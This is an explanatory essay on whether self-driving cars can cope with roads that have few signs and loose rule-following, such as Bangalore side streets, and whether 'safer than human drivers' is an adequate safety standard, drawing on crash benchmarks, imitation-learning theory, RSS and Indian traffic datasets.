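# Autonomous driving on roads with few signs and loose rule-following, and whether "safer than human drivers" is a sufficient standard

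## The two claims and the terms they rest on

Autonomous driving is the operation of a road vehicle by software instead of a human driver. It is already an ordinary commercial service in some places. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its driverless taxis to the public in 14 cities by early September 2026. American cities mostly have painted lanes, working traffic lights and drivers who usually obey them. Much of the world's traffic moves on roads with fewer painted lanes and working lights, among drivers who follow the rules less closely. The debate over whether driverless cars could work on those roads, and over how safe they must be anywhere, depends on two claims that people often confuse.

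Messe Frankfurt's *Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a filmed drive through Bangalore, an Indian city of 12 million people, in a self-driving prototype from Minus Zero, a local start-up. A person sits at the wheel but touches the controls only in an emergency. The car drives down a narrow side street that is quiet by Bangalore's standards and has no lane markings, traffic lights, signs or pavement. Vans, cars and scooters line both sides, children run between them, and four office chairs stand in the road. Two scooters overtake the car at once, one on each side, and the rider on the right almost enters the oncoming traffic. More scooters pass and then cut in front of the car without signalling. Traffic jams at a junction and clears inch by inch, and a few minutes later a cow blocks the way.

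One claim is that driving systems trained on orderly traffic may fail on a street like that. The Drive's *Self-Driving Cars Are Flummoxed by India's Chaotic Roads* reported in 2017 that Travis Kalanick, who had recently been head of Uber, had called India the last place to develop self-driving cars. A researcher at Cochin University makes the claim more usefully in Electronics For You's *AI and Autonomous Vehicles in India*, writing that systems in India "cannot simply replicate solutions developed elsewhere" and need Indian training data. The strongest form of the claim is about what a system has learned more than how crowded the road is. On an orderly road, a driver can infer from a lane line roughly where the next car will be in three seconds, and from a red light who is going to stop. Software that has learned these patterns from many examples may keep applying them where they do not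 hold, and its predictions would then be wrong but confident, which is worse than being uncertain.

The other claim is that a driving system need only be significantly safer than the average human driver. The argument for it is that human drivers kill people every day, so waiting for a nearly perfect system allows deaths that a merely safer one would have prevented. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* gives "better than a human driver" as the working standard for autonomous vehicles in the United States, where companies largely decide for themselves when they have met it. The Australian transport research centre iMOVE, summarising German guidelines, goes further and calls automated driving an "ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than people do.

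The two claims answer different questions. One is whether a system will work on a given road, a factual question that tests can in principle settle. The other is how good a system must be before anyone may deploy it, which is a choice of standard that crash data alone cannot settle. The questions are connected in practice, because "safer than the average driver" always means safer on some particular set of roads. The claims are also in tension. India has nearly 11% of the world's road deaths but around 1% of its vehicles, by the figures in Electronics For You. The case for accepting any system that beats human driving is therefore especially strong there, but if the claim about orderly training is right, India is also a country where an imported system is least likely to beat it.

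### What "unstructured" covers

An unstructured road environment is a road where signs, signals or lane markings are missing or unreliable, or where road users often disregard formal rules. *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (2026) concerns traffic in which lane markings are "absent or disregarded", which are different problems for a driving system. A camera cannot detect markings that are absent, but it can easily detect markings that drivers disregard, and the system then goes wrong if it expects cars to stay in their lanes. Many writers also include heterogeneous traffic, in which cars, scooters, rickshaws, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians and animals share the same space. *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) combines all these features, describing structured roads as having well-defined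 lanes, obedient drivers and organised movement of vehicles and pedestrians.

Missing infrastructure, mixed road users and weak rule adherence can each occur without the other two, or nearly so.

Open-pit mines are a good example of missing infrastructure. *UnsDrive* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes haul roads that have no lane markings or curbs and whose layout changes as digging proceeds. However, mines have no street crowds, and the trucks work under site rules. Country roads are a milder example. The forest and farm routes in *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), a collection of sensor recordings for driving research, are mostly dirt and gravel. *Boreas Road Trip* classes its city routes as "structured" even though trams, cyclists and pedestrians share them, so the word there describes the built surroundings, not behaviour.

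*HetroD* (2026) is a set of drone recordings of mixed traffic on well-equipped roads, where the difficulty comes from the road users rather than from missing infrastructure. It contains 65,400 recorded paths, a large share of them from vulnerable road users, meaning people with no vehicle body to protect them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It also includes detailed maps and traffic signal states.

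Weak rule adherence by itself is harder to find. The nearest example is IIM Bangalore's essay *Reclaiming Bengaluru Road Rage* (2026), which sets aside potholes and unmarked speed bumps and complains about drivers who break an existing rule by driving the wrong way down one-way streets. But the essay is one resident's complaint about a city that has all three problems, and it would take measurements to separate them in more than argument.

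A fourth property is whether the road is familiar to the system. Munich is an orderly city, but Waymo still planned to send manually driven cars there to map the streets and adjust its system to the city's "distinct driving conditions" before starting public service towards the end of 2027 (Vimal, 2026). *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of region-specific driving knowledge, includes among its national rules an Indian road sign that orders drivers to sound the horn. The sign is part of the formal road structure, but a system from a country without it may be unable to interpret it. Conversely, the Bangalore side street is unstructured by any definition but familiar to a prototype that learns to drive in Bangalore.

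Moving a system from an American suburb to that side street changes all four properties at once. If it then drives badly, the result alone does not show which change caused the problem, and the remedies differ. A city can paint lanes and a developer can collect local data, but neither can quickly make drivers obey a one-way sign.

### How a driving system works

The conventional design is a chain of separate modules. The first, perception, turns raw sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Waymo's current hardware has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. Many systems also carry a high-definition map, built beforehand by the operator driving every street manually. The car works out its position on this map, so it has the lanes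 and junctions in memory before its sensors detect them. The motion prediction module then forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses those forecasts to choose the car's path and speed, and a control module turns that choice into steering, braking and acceleration.

Suppose a scooter comes up on the right of the car in Bangalore. Perception has to distinguish it from the parked ones. Motion prediction has to estimate the probability that it will cut in, with no indicator or lane to go by. The planner then has to decide whether to slow down in case it does, although a car that slows for every scooter will hardly move. The Drive described a test car from the Indian manufacturer Tata that braked unnecessarily because so many people and things were moving around it. Mistakes in perception or prediction also affect the planner, since it can only work with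 the objects and forecasts it receives.

An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path. Developers often train it by imitation learning, in which it copies recorded human driving. Such a system can still depend on lanes, even though nobody has programmed a lane rule into it. Lukas Wuttke, the founder of an AI start-up, explains to Messe Frankfurt that developers never tell the network not to cross a white line; it learns from examples that it usually must not but sometimes may. This makes the system flexible, but the assumption about lanes is now in the training data, where it is harder to inspect than in a program. Zeng and colleagues argue that existing end-to-end methods struggle in mines because their developers designed them around urban structure.

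The general name for this problem is distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it encounters in use. If *x* is the system's input and *y* is the right prediction or response, training data reflect how often each input occurs, p(*x*), and which responses go with it, p(*y*|*x*), either of which can change.

In covariate shift, p(*x*) changes while p(*y*|*x*) stays the same. Wuttke describes American systems that had never operated at Halloween and malfunctioned because they did not recognize children in costume as human beings. The right response to a child in the road had not changed, only the child's appearance.

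In concept shift, p(*y*|*x*) itself changes, so the same scene calls for a different prediction or response. Messe Frankfurt gives the example of an obstacle that a driver could pass by mounting the kerb. The point at which drivers do so differs between Bangalore and Berlin, so a system could recognise every object in the scene and still choose wrongly. Weak rule adherence tends to produce this kind of shift. *IDD* (2018), the paper behind an Indian image collection, reported that motorbikes and autorickshaws are less likely to follow traffic discipline, which weakens the connection between what a sign or signal requires and what the traffic does.

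### Driver assistance, driverless cars and where they may go

A car that keeps its lane on a motorway while its owner watches the road differs in kind from a robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sets out the usual scale, with levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the system may steer and brake, but the human is responsible throughout, which the American road-safety regulator NHTSA summarises as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system drives and a human must be ready to take over when it asks. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the occupants are only passengers, but the system can operate only in what NHTSA calls "limited service areas". A Level 5 system would work on all roads in all conditions.

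This distinction affects how to read the evidence, because with driver assistance a crash record reflects both the software and the human, and an attentive human can correct many of the software's mistakes before they cause a crash. The same caution applies to prototypes with a safety driver. The Bangalore film shows that Minus Zero's system can get through that street, but not how it would perform over thousands of such trips with the front seat empty.

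A Level 4 service is limited to its operational design domain, the places, roads, speeds and conditions for which the developer designed the system. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes declaring a domain as making a promise to the public about what a feature can do. A domain can cover only parking areas or most of a large city. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), for example, sets rules for automated valet parking, which operates in parking areas at no more than 30 km/h. The developer proposes the boundary, and a sensible developer draws it around roads the system handles well. Companies can therefore build a good business without ever testing the claim about disorderly roads.

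### The human benchmark and the positive risk balance

The claim that a system is safer than human drivers needs a human benchmark, which is the human crash rate to compare with the system's own. Waymo calculates its benchmark by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles all passenger vehicles travel, using data from the counties where it operates and excluding freeways. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate because a federal estimate puts the share not reported to police at about 32%.

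The human crash rate depends heavily on what is counted and where. Two cars that hit each other make one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a driverless fleet's operator counts its own vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, so an analyst who compared a fleet with the first figure would make human drivers look far safer than they are. Location matters even more. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 vehicles per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The "average human driver" therefore varies by place, and the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The standard in the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving, which a United Nations forum approved in June 2026, is at least the performance of a *competent* human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road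 for driverless vehicles* (2026).

A positive risk balance requires that a driving system cause no more harm overall than comparable human driving. The phrase goes back to *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of Germany's Ethics Commission, which words the requirement more carefully than most later uses do. It says that licensing automated systems "is not justifiable unless" it promises at least some reduction in harm. This necessary condition rules out systems that do worse than people, but leaves open whether every system that does better should be allowed. The Commission added that unavoidable residual risks do not rule out introducing the systems if the balance is fundamentally positive, and that introducing them "may be" ethically mandated where it can limit damage. iMOVE's summary changes "may be" to "is", and anyone who cites the German rules as proof that beating the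 average driver is enough is relying on that summary.

Waymo's record clears a positive risk balance comfortably where the company operates, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. What that says about other roads follows from how the benchmark works. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its own driving that takes place there. In symbols,

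benchmark = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + *w*₃*b*₃ + …

where *b* is the human crash rate in an area and *w* the fraction of Waymo's miles driven in it. This is the right way to make the comparison fair, since otherwise a fleet could look good by staying on easy streets. It also means that an area where Waymo does not drive has a weight of zero. Such an area contributes nothing to the human side of the comparison and nothing to Waymo's side, so the result would be the same whether the system could manage those streets perfectly or not at all.

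Waymo limits its conclusion to "the same geographical areas where it operates". All the miles in its data come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo also acknowledges that the data include no appreciable snowfall, and it says the comparison is not meant to establish what counts as safe enough.

There is some evidence that the skill carries over to new cities. Waymo (2025) says that it checks its driving in each new city against a proven baseline, refines the software for local peculiarities, and finds fewer of these with every city it enters. If so, unfamiliarity is becoming less of a problem for Waymo, at least among cities that it has chosen and prepared for. Besides being unfamiliar, the Bangalore side street would have missing infrastructure, a different mix of road users and looser rules, and the record includes no miles from streets like it.

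## Theory: why missing signs and loose rules make driving harder to automate

Red lights, lane lines and the convention of keeping to one side narrow the range of things that other people are likely to do next. Where these are missing or ignored, a driver has to predict what people will do mostly by watching them closely and knowing how people tend to behave in that place.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, names two benefits of clear road structure. First, vehicles can predict each other's movements, because each should stay on its route and change speed only at a limited rate. Second, in an emergency, a car can brake along its own route and stop moving sideways, whichever vehicle poses the danger. A car that instead steered away from the nearest scooter might steer into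 another, and with three scooters around it there might be no consistent way to respond.

### What each part of the system loses

With painted lines, the perception module can measure how far the car is from the edge of its lane and assign every other vehicle to a lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this exact by converting any curved lane into a straight strip, so that each vehicle has one position along the lane and another across it. "In front", "beside" and "cutting in" then have precise meanings. On a street without lines, the cameras and lidar may still detect a scooter, but the software has no lane to place it in and so no simple test of whether it is in the car's way.

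Planners commonly start from the centre line of a mapped lane and deviate from it only for a reason, but this default path stops being useful when drivers ignore the lanes. If four columns of traffic squeeze onto a road with three mapped lanes, for example, the centre line of the middle lane runs between the second and third columns, so a car that follows it will straddle two streams of traffic. The map itself can also become hard to use if the car cannot see the landmarks it needs to locate itself. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that a dense crowd may block a robot's view of every landmark, although this should affect a car with sensors on its roof less than a small robot.

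Motion prediction is harder when the system can't assume that people will yield. At a marked junction, the prediction module can consider just a few actions for a nearby car (going straight, turning or stopping at the line) and treat a car facing a stop sign as very likely to stop. The planner relies on that forecast to decide when to cross. If drivers stop only when they expect the other driver not to give way, the forecast has to depend on approach speed, vehicle size and the driver's boldness, which are harder to assess than whether there is a stop sign.

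### The same scene with a different meaning

The difference between covariate shift and concept shift shows why this last loss is the hardest to repair. A system's average error in some place is

average error = Σ p(*x*) · p(*y*|*x*) · loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)

where the sum runs over all inputs *x* and outcomes *y*, *f*(*x*) is the system's prediction, and the loss measures how bad that prediction is when *y* happens. Training makes this sum small for the p(*x*) and p(*y*|*x*) of the training roads.

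Under covariate shift, as with the Halloween costumes, the system more often meets sights that were rare in its training data. Bad weather is another case. *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (Khurram, Moeini et al., 2025) describes how rain, snow and fog reduce visibility and corrupt lidar data. Examples of pedestrians in fog from any country would help, and if the old data contain a few, developers can give them more weight.

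Concept shift changes p(*y*|*x*), so the old examples now give the wrong answer, and training on more of them only makes the system more confident in it.

Yielding makes a good worked example, with invented but plausible numbers. Call it a crossing conflict when two road users' paths will meet unless one gives way, and suppose a car meets 10 of these per kilometre. If 98% of the others yield when they should, the car faces

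10 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.2 unyielded conflicts per kilometre,

or one every 5 km. If only 60% yield, it faces

10 × (1 − 0.60) = 4 per kilometre,

or one every 250 metres. At 30 km/h, that is one every 30 seconds where there used to be one every ten minutes. The number of encounters has not changed, and the scene may look the same too: a rider waiting at the mouth of a side street has the same posture and the same scooter in both places. A predictor trained in the first place still gives him a 2% chance of pulling out, when the true figure is 40%.

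When another road user fails to yield, the car can usually brake in time to avoid a crash. But if it has to rely on braking twenty times as often, its braking must be far more reliable to give the same level of safety.

The shift is also easy to detect if the system keeps a count of yields. At a yielding rate of 98%, and treating encounters as independent, the chance of seeing six or fewer yields in ten is about 1 in 33,000, so a single kilometre of the looser traffic would be enough to show that something had changed. If the recent yielding rate is part of the input *x*, much of the concept shift becomes covariate shift again, because the right response once more depends on what the system has observed. Many research planners have no such memory. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives planners three seconds of history in its simulated scenarios, which is rarely enough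 to estimate a yielding rate.

### How small errors grow

Imitation learning has another weakness, which would exist even if the road never changed. The recordings show what good drivers do in the situations that good drivers get into. A mistake can put the trained system in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard result, which comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If a system disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the expert's own situations, then over a drive of *T* decisions

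*J*(system) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

where *J* is the total cost of the drive and each decision costs at most 1. If mistakes did not breed further mistakes, the extra term would be *T*ε. The square is a worst case, but a real one, since there are problems in which the extra cost does grow that fast.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. If a system has a chance ε of making an error at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). If it is completely lost from then on, every remaining step also counts as an error. A system that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 would be lost, on average, for about 18 of the 600 decisions in a one-minute drive. In a two-minute drive, it would be lost for about 69, nearly four times as many. If it recovered immediately from each error, the figures would be 0.06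 and 0.12.

The extra cost therefore depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound in which the extra cost is *uT*ε. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in the situations that the system itself gets into. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive.

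Lanes help a car recover from errors in two ways. First, lane lines give it a constant reference, so a car that has drifted 40 cm to the left can detect how far it has drifted and which way to steer. On a street without lines, it has to judge its position from parked vehicles, walls and other traffic, some of which move. Canevaro and colleagues found in simulation that a rule-based planner's lane-following logic helped it correct deviations that imitation-trained planners let grow. Second, lanes reserve room for the correction. On a marked road, the 40 cm is normally still free when the car steers back, but in dense traffic without lanes, a scooter may already be there. Recovery would then be harder even for an expert who took over at that moment, which corresponds to a larger *u* in the theorem.

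Ross and colleagues propose a remedy, a training method called DAgger. The system drives, an expert labels the correct action for each situation it encountered, and the system trains again on the growing set of examples. They used it to teach a program to steer in a racing game. On public roads, an expert would have to label situations created by the system's own mistakes, and on a crowded street those are hard to produce safely except in a simulator.

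The squared term can sometimes be avoided. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can achieve linear growth if training penalises the system for giving low probability to the expert's actions. Their result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a system that uses one policy throughout and is flexible enough to represent the expert. If the expert's choices vary, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, though a condition similar to recoverability can again remove it. Drivers edging through an unmarked junction vary in what they do, so the quadratic worst case is probably the relevant one. All of this theory also assumes that the system drives in the environment where the recordings were made, so moving to a different kind of traffic adds another problem.

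### Crowds that would make room

The opposite failure is to avoid dangerous mistakes by not moving. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem, which he had earlier described with Andreas Krause. When a crowd is dense enough, the planner classes every path forward as unsafe, and the robot either stops or makes pointless evasive manoeuvres. Yet a usable path normally exists, since people regularly walk through such crowds.

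An obvious suspect is uncertainty. Forecasts of where each person will be get vaguer with every step into the future, until the areas of possible danger merge and block the way. Many engineers accordingly tried to improve the forecasts. Trautman shows that this cannot be enough. Suppose the robot knows in advance exactly where everyone will walk. The cost of its best path is then

min *c*(robot's path, path₁, path₂, …, pathₙ)

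with the other *n* paths already fixed. The floor area does not grow, so as *n* increases the paths fill it, and the minimum cost rises without limit. Adding uncertainty only makes matters worse. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to force a detour on such a robot, although they would happily step apart for it. In one of Trautman's runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

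The error is in treating the other paths as fixed. People in crowds avoid each other jointly, each giving up a little space. Trautman therefore has the robot forecast everyone's path *together with its own*. The model begins with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, then multiplies in a factor for every pair at every moment,

1 − α exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

where *d* is the distance between the two. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls towards 1 − α as they meet, so the model gives little probability to combinations of paths that pass too close. What remains probable are futures in which everybody bends a little, and the robot follows its own part in one of those. If a particular person fails to give way, new observations outweigh the expectation that she will, and the robot goes round her. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will just move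 aside for the robot, which he says would make it obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

He tested the method over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a widely used reactive method proved inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. This is good evidence about small robots among students, but a car is heavier and faster, and misjudging whether a pedestrian will step aside could cause serious injury at 30 km/h.

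The solution also needs local knowledge. Trautman set *h*, the safety margin, from the closest distance at which two pedestrians passed each other, and that distance may well differ between a Californian canteen and a market street in Bangalore. The solution also depends on other people cooperating. *Frozone* (2020), which describes a method for steering a robot away from zones where it is likely to get stuck, concludes that freezing cannot be avoided altogether "without human cooperation".

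### Cars that always yield

People make room for a car partly out of courtesy and partly because it might hit them. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, asks what happens when the second reason disappears. He treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which the player who gives way loses a little time and both lose badly if neither does. A pedestrian will step out if

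*b* > *q* · *L*

where *b* is the benefit of crossing now, *L* is the loss from being hit, and *q* is the chance that the car does not stop. With a human driver, *q* is small but *L* is enormous, and the driver could be drunk or looking at a phone. Most people therefore wait even when they have the right of way. If everyone knows that a self-driving car will always stop, *q* is practically zero and the pedestrian always goes. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* reports exactly these two outcomes from his model: the pedestrian lost to the human driver and won against the automated car.

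UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball's journal article, which says the passenger's experience would be like driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". Cyclists, other drivers and automated cars set to yield less often could also exploit the car.

As Millard-Ball acknowledges, the argument works only where the car has enough distance to brake, so it applies much more to city streets than to fast roads. People also have to know which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that they may hesitate during a gradual rollout because they cannot tell. This is less likely with robotaxis, which carry conspicuous sensors and often a company logo. The model also leaves out manners, which can keep people on the pavement even when they don't fear being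 hit.

Still, the game reveals a problem with training on local recordings of human-driven cars, which show how people behave towards human drivers. If people learn that the automated car always stops, fewer of them will yield to it than the recordings suggest, so the car itself will have changed p(*y*|*x*). Scientific American expects local crossing customs to become irrelevant once every car obeys the law and yields.

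Where the gap customarily goes to whoever takes it, drivers already know how to exploit such a car. The car would have to wait for a gap that nobody else wants, which may take a long time in busy traffic. Trautman's solution therefore conflicts with the problem Millard-Ball describes. The robot gets through by relying on people to make room, but people will make room for a car only if it sometimes keeps moving. A developer has to decide how assertive the car may be, and the acceptable level depends on where it drives.

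### Formal safety rules and local custom

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for safe distances and right of way. The rules are meant to ensure that an automated car never *causes* an accident. No car can guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. RSS starts from five common-sense rules: a car must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where it cannot see, and must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

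The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance. In slightly simplified notation,

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* now stands for the speed of the front car, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst within stated bounds. The front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate *B*. The rear car accelerates at *a* throughout its response time, then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance that the front car covers.

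If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 23 metres. At 15 km/h it is about 4.6 metres. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car that does this will never hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of the model with a computer theorem prover.

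The proof depends on its assumptions, so the guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*. Setting *B* very high makes the assumption safe but leaves the car too cautious to be useful. With an infinite *B*, the car assumes that anything ahead could stop instantly, and the 23 metres become 35. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should choose reasonable values. The model is meant to capture the legal duty of care, which they say "must follow societal norms". They wanted a system that could scale to "anywhere in the developed countries", and this aim may have made the norms look more uniform than they are.

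Several of the assumptions, including those about following distance and sideways movement, depend on custom. At 15 km/h in dense traffic, a gap of 4.6 metres is more than twice the length of a scooter, and where riders treat any such gap as available, one will take it. The RSS car then has to drop back to restore its distance, which makes room for the next rider. Two vehicles side by side also need half a metre between them, plus a small allowance for wobble, if each could accelerate towards the other at 1 m/s² for half a second and then brake sideways at the same rate. The scooters that passed Minus Zero's prototype on both sides in Bangalore may well have left less. Canevaro and colleagues had a similar problem when scoring simulated driving. Under thresholds set for mainly North American traffic, the average score of recorded human drivers on their mostly German test streets fell from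 about 90 to 65, largely because of manoeuvres that had been safe.

Right of way is perhaps the assumption in RSS that depends most on local habits. RSS gives one route priority over another, and a car with priority can drive normally so long as the other car is still able to stop. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street. On a road with a pavement, the model lets the car assume that nobody will suddenly run out, since that is a common-sense expectation there. If somebody does step out too close for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under the model. In a city where people routinely walk in the road because the pavement is broken or full of parked scooters, that expectation no longer holds, and a car that relied on it would misjudge those pedestrians.

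*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates parts of RSS into formal logic, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it reflects what a particular society accepts. The mathematics of RSS can handle missing lane markings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to the wide roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe, which has recognisable routes but no clear lanes, and to car parks, which have neither. In a car park, they replace the lane with the set of curves that each vehicle could physically follow. The model can also accommodate different customs, provided that somebody measures them and chooses the parameter values.

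A harder limit is that RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a crash. If all road users followed its rules, there would be no collisions. But if 40% of them fail to yield, a car can follow the rules perfectly and still be in many crashes that are legally someone else's fault, even though RSS requires it to take evasive action where it can. Whether a system is safer than human drivers is judged by injuries, regardless of fault, so a car that is never to blame can still have a poor safety record.

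### The case for disorderly traffic

A serious counterargument is that low speeds can make disorderly streets safer. Under the same assumptions as before, a car needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h but less than 6 metres from 15 km/h, and at the lower speed it carries about one eleventh of the energy into a collision. Harm per kilometre depends on the number of conflicts, the share that end in a crash, and the severity of each crash. The disorderly street in the worked example has twenty times as many unyielded conflicts, but it is still safer if each of its four conflicts, at walking or cycling pace, is less than one twentieth as likely to seriously injure someone as a conflict at 50 km/h. In very slow traffic, a wrong prediction may lead only to sharp braking.

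The people in such traffic are also good at handling it. Trautman's diners did not follow lane markings, and they made room for each other and for a robot. Behaviour under loose rules can still follow patterns. A yielding rate of 60% may conceal quite regular habits about who gives way to whom, and software can learn habits. Under concept shift, a system trained on the old data learns the wrong p(*y*|*x*), but the new one is not necessarily harder to learn. A developer can collect local recordings, or use self-play, in which copies of a system learn by driving among one another in simulation. The theory therefore predicts trouble more clearly for a system that moves from orderly to disorderly traffic than for one that learned in disorderly traffic.

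The argument about speed applies to some roads more than others. Traffic is slow on a jammed side street but may be fast on an unmarked rural highway, and the same city road can be crowded at noon and fast at midnight. India's disproportionate share of road deaths also suggests that skilful negotiation is not enough to keep people safe. Poor roads, vehicles and emergency care also contribute to those deaths, so the death toll cannot show how dangerous the negotiating itself is.

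Some European towns have deliberately removed signs and markings. In a shared-space street, drivers, cyclists and pedestrians use the same surface with few or no formal priorities, on the theory that uncertainty makes drivers slow down and look at people. The best-known example is the Dutch town of Drachten, which took out most of its traffic lights and has a reputation for success. Planners chose and redesigned these streets, in towns where drivers mostly obey the rules elsewhere, so they are better evidence that traffic can work without signs than that it can work without shared norms. Huseyin (2016), in *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study*, reports that Millard-Ball would encourage such ambiguity for automated cars too, citing the *woonerf*, a Dutch type of residential street where cars move at about walking pace. People could easily exploit a car that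 always yields on a woonerf, but the delay would matter little because drivers don't use these streets to save time.

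## Measurements of disorderly traffic and tests of recognition

The worked example on yielding used invented numbers, but researchers have been recording real disorderly traffic since at least 2018, mostly in India. They usually publish datasets of images, videos or tracked paths in which people have marked the road users. Many datasets come with a test of how well existing software recognises or predicts what is in them.

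### What the recordings contain

*IDD*, the Indian image collection, has 10,004 labelled images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. *IDD* compares them with the about 5,000 images in Cityscapes, a standard collection from European cities. The Indian set has almost twice as many road users in twice as many images, so an average image is no more crowded. But the kinds of road user differ, and they fill more of the picture. Most types of vehicle cover five to ten times as many pixels in total as in Cityscapes, and motorbikes often carry several people. The edge of the road may be a strip of mud that a car could use if it had to.

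Lidar recordings also show how close together everything is. *IDD-3D* (Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues, 2022) reports 50 to 60 or more objects in some frames from Hyderabad, whereas 20 to 30 is considered dense in other datasets. The average is only about 14 per frame (223,000 labelled objects in 15,500 frames), while the paper's totals for Waymo's public dataset work out at about 52. Part of the reason is that nearby vehicles block the lidar's view of everything behind them. Within 25 metres, the Hyderabad frames are denser than those of two large datasets from more orderly traffic, so a system there has less time to react to each object, though it may have fewer to track.

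The mix of road users depends on where the footage is recorded. *METEOR* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,250 one-minute dashcam clips from in and around Hyderabad, with up to 40 road users of nine types in a single frame. Pedestrians, motorbikes and bicycles outnumber passenger cars. *RoadscapesQA* (Iyer, Rathinagiriswaran and Jyothikamalesh, 2026), recorded in Coimbatore and Kochi and along the highway between them, has nearly twice as many labelled cars as motorcycles. Its roughly 9,000 images contain 26 animals, so the cow in the Bangalore film is a rare event, but a car still has to cope with it.

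Mixed traffic also occurs on well-equipped roads, as in the *HetroD* recordings. *SIND* (2022) covers seven hours at a junction with traffic lights in Tianjin, China, where vulnerable road users made up as much as 62.6% of the traffic.

Lane-keeping is harder to measure. Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar (2026), in *MotoVerse*, recorded Indian traffic from a motorcycle and judged that road users frequently strayed from the lanes in 457 of 949 clips, or 48%. But traffic that ignores lanes still has patterns. Ali (2025), in *Microscopic Vehicle Trajectory Datasets from UAV-collected Video for Heterogeneous, Area-Based Urban Traffic*, tracked vehicles by drone at six sites in India's capital region and found lane-keeping preferences even there. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) analyses 36 minutes of drone video from a nominally six-lane road in Chennai and describes stop-and-go waves forming and spreading,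 as they do on ordinary motorways. Both findings support the idea that software could learn how such traffic behaves.

METEOR labels rule-breaking in the form of red-light running, driving in the wrong lane and illegal turns. It also labels aggressive lane changes separately on roads with and without markings, which distinguishes drivers who ignore lane markings from those who have none to follow. *SIND* shows riders running red lights, pedestrians crossing diagonally and vehicles driving onto the pavement at the Tianjin junction while the signals were working.

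Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FLUID*, counted an average of 2.8 vehicle conflicts a minute at junctions with traffic lights, involving about 15% of motor vehicles. This is the closest figure to the unyielded conflicts in the worked example, but it would be more informative if compared with a count made the same way in an orderly city.

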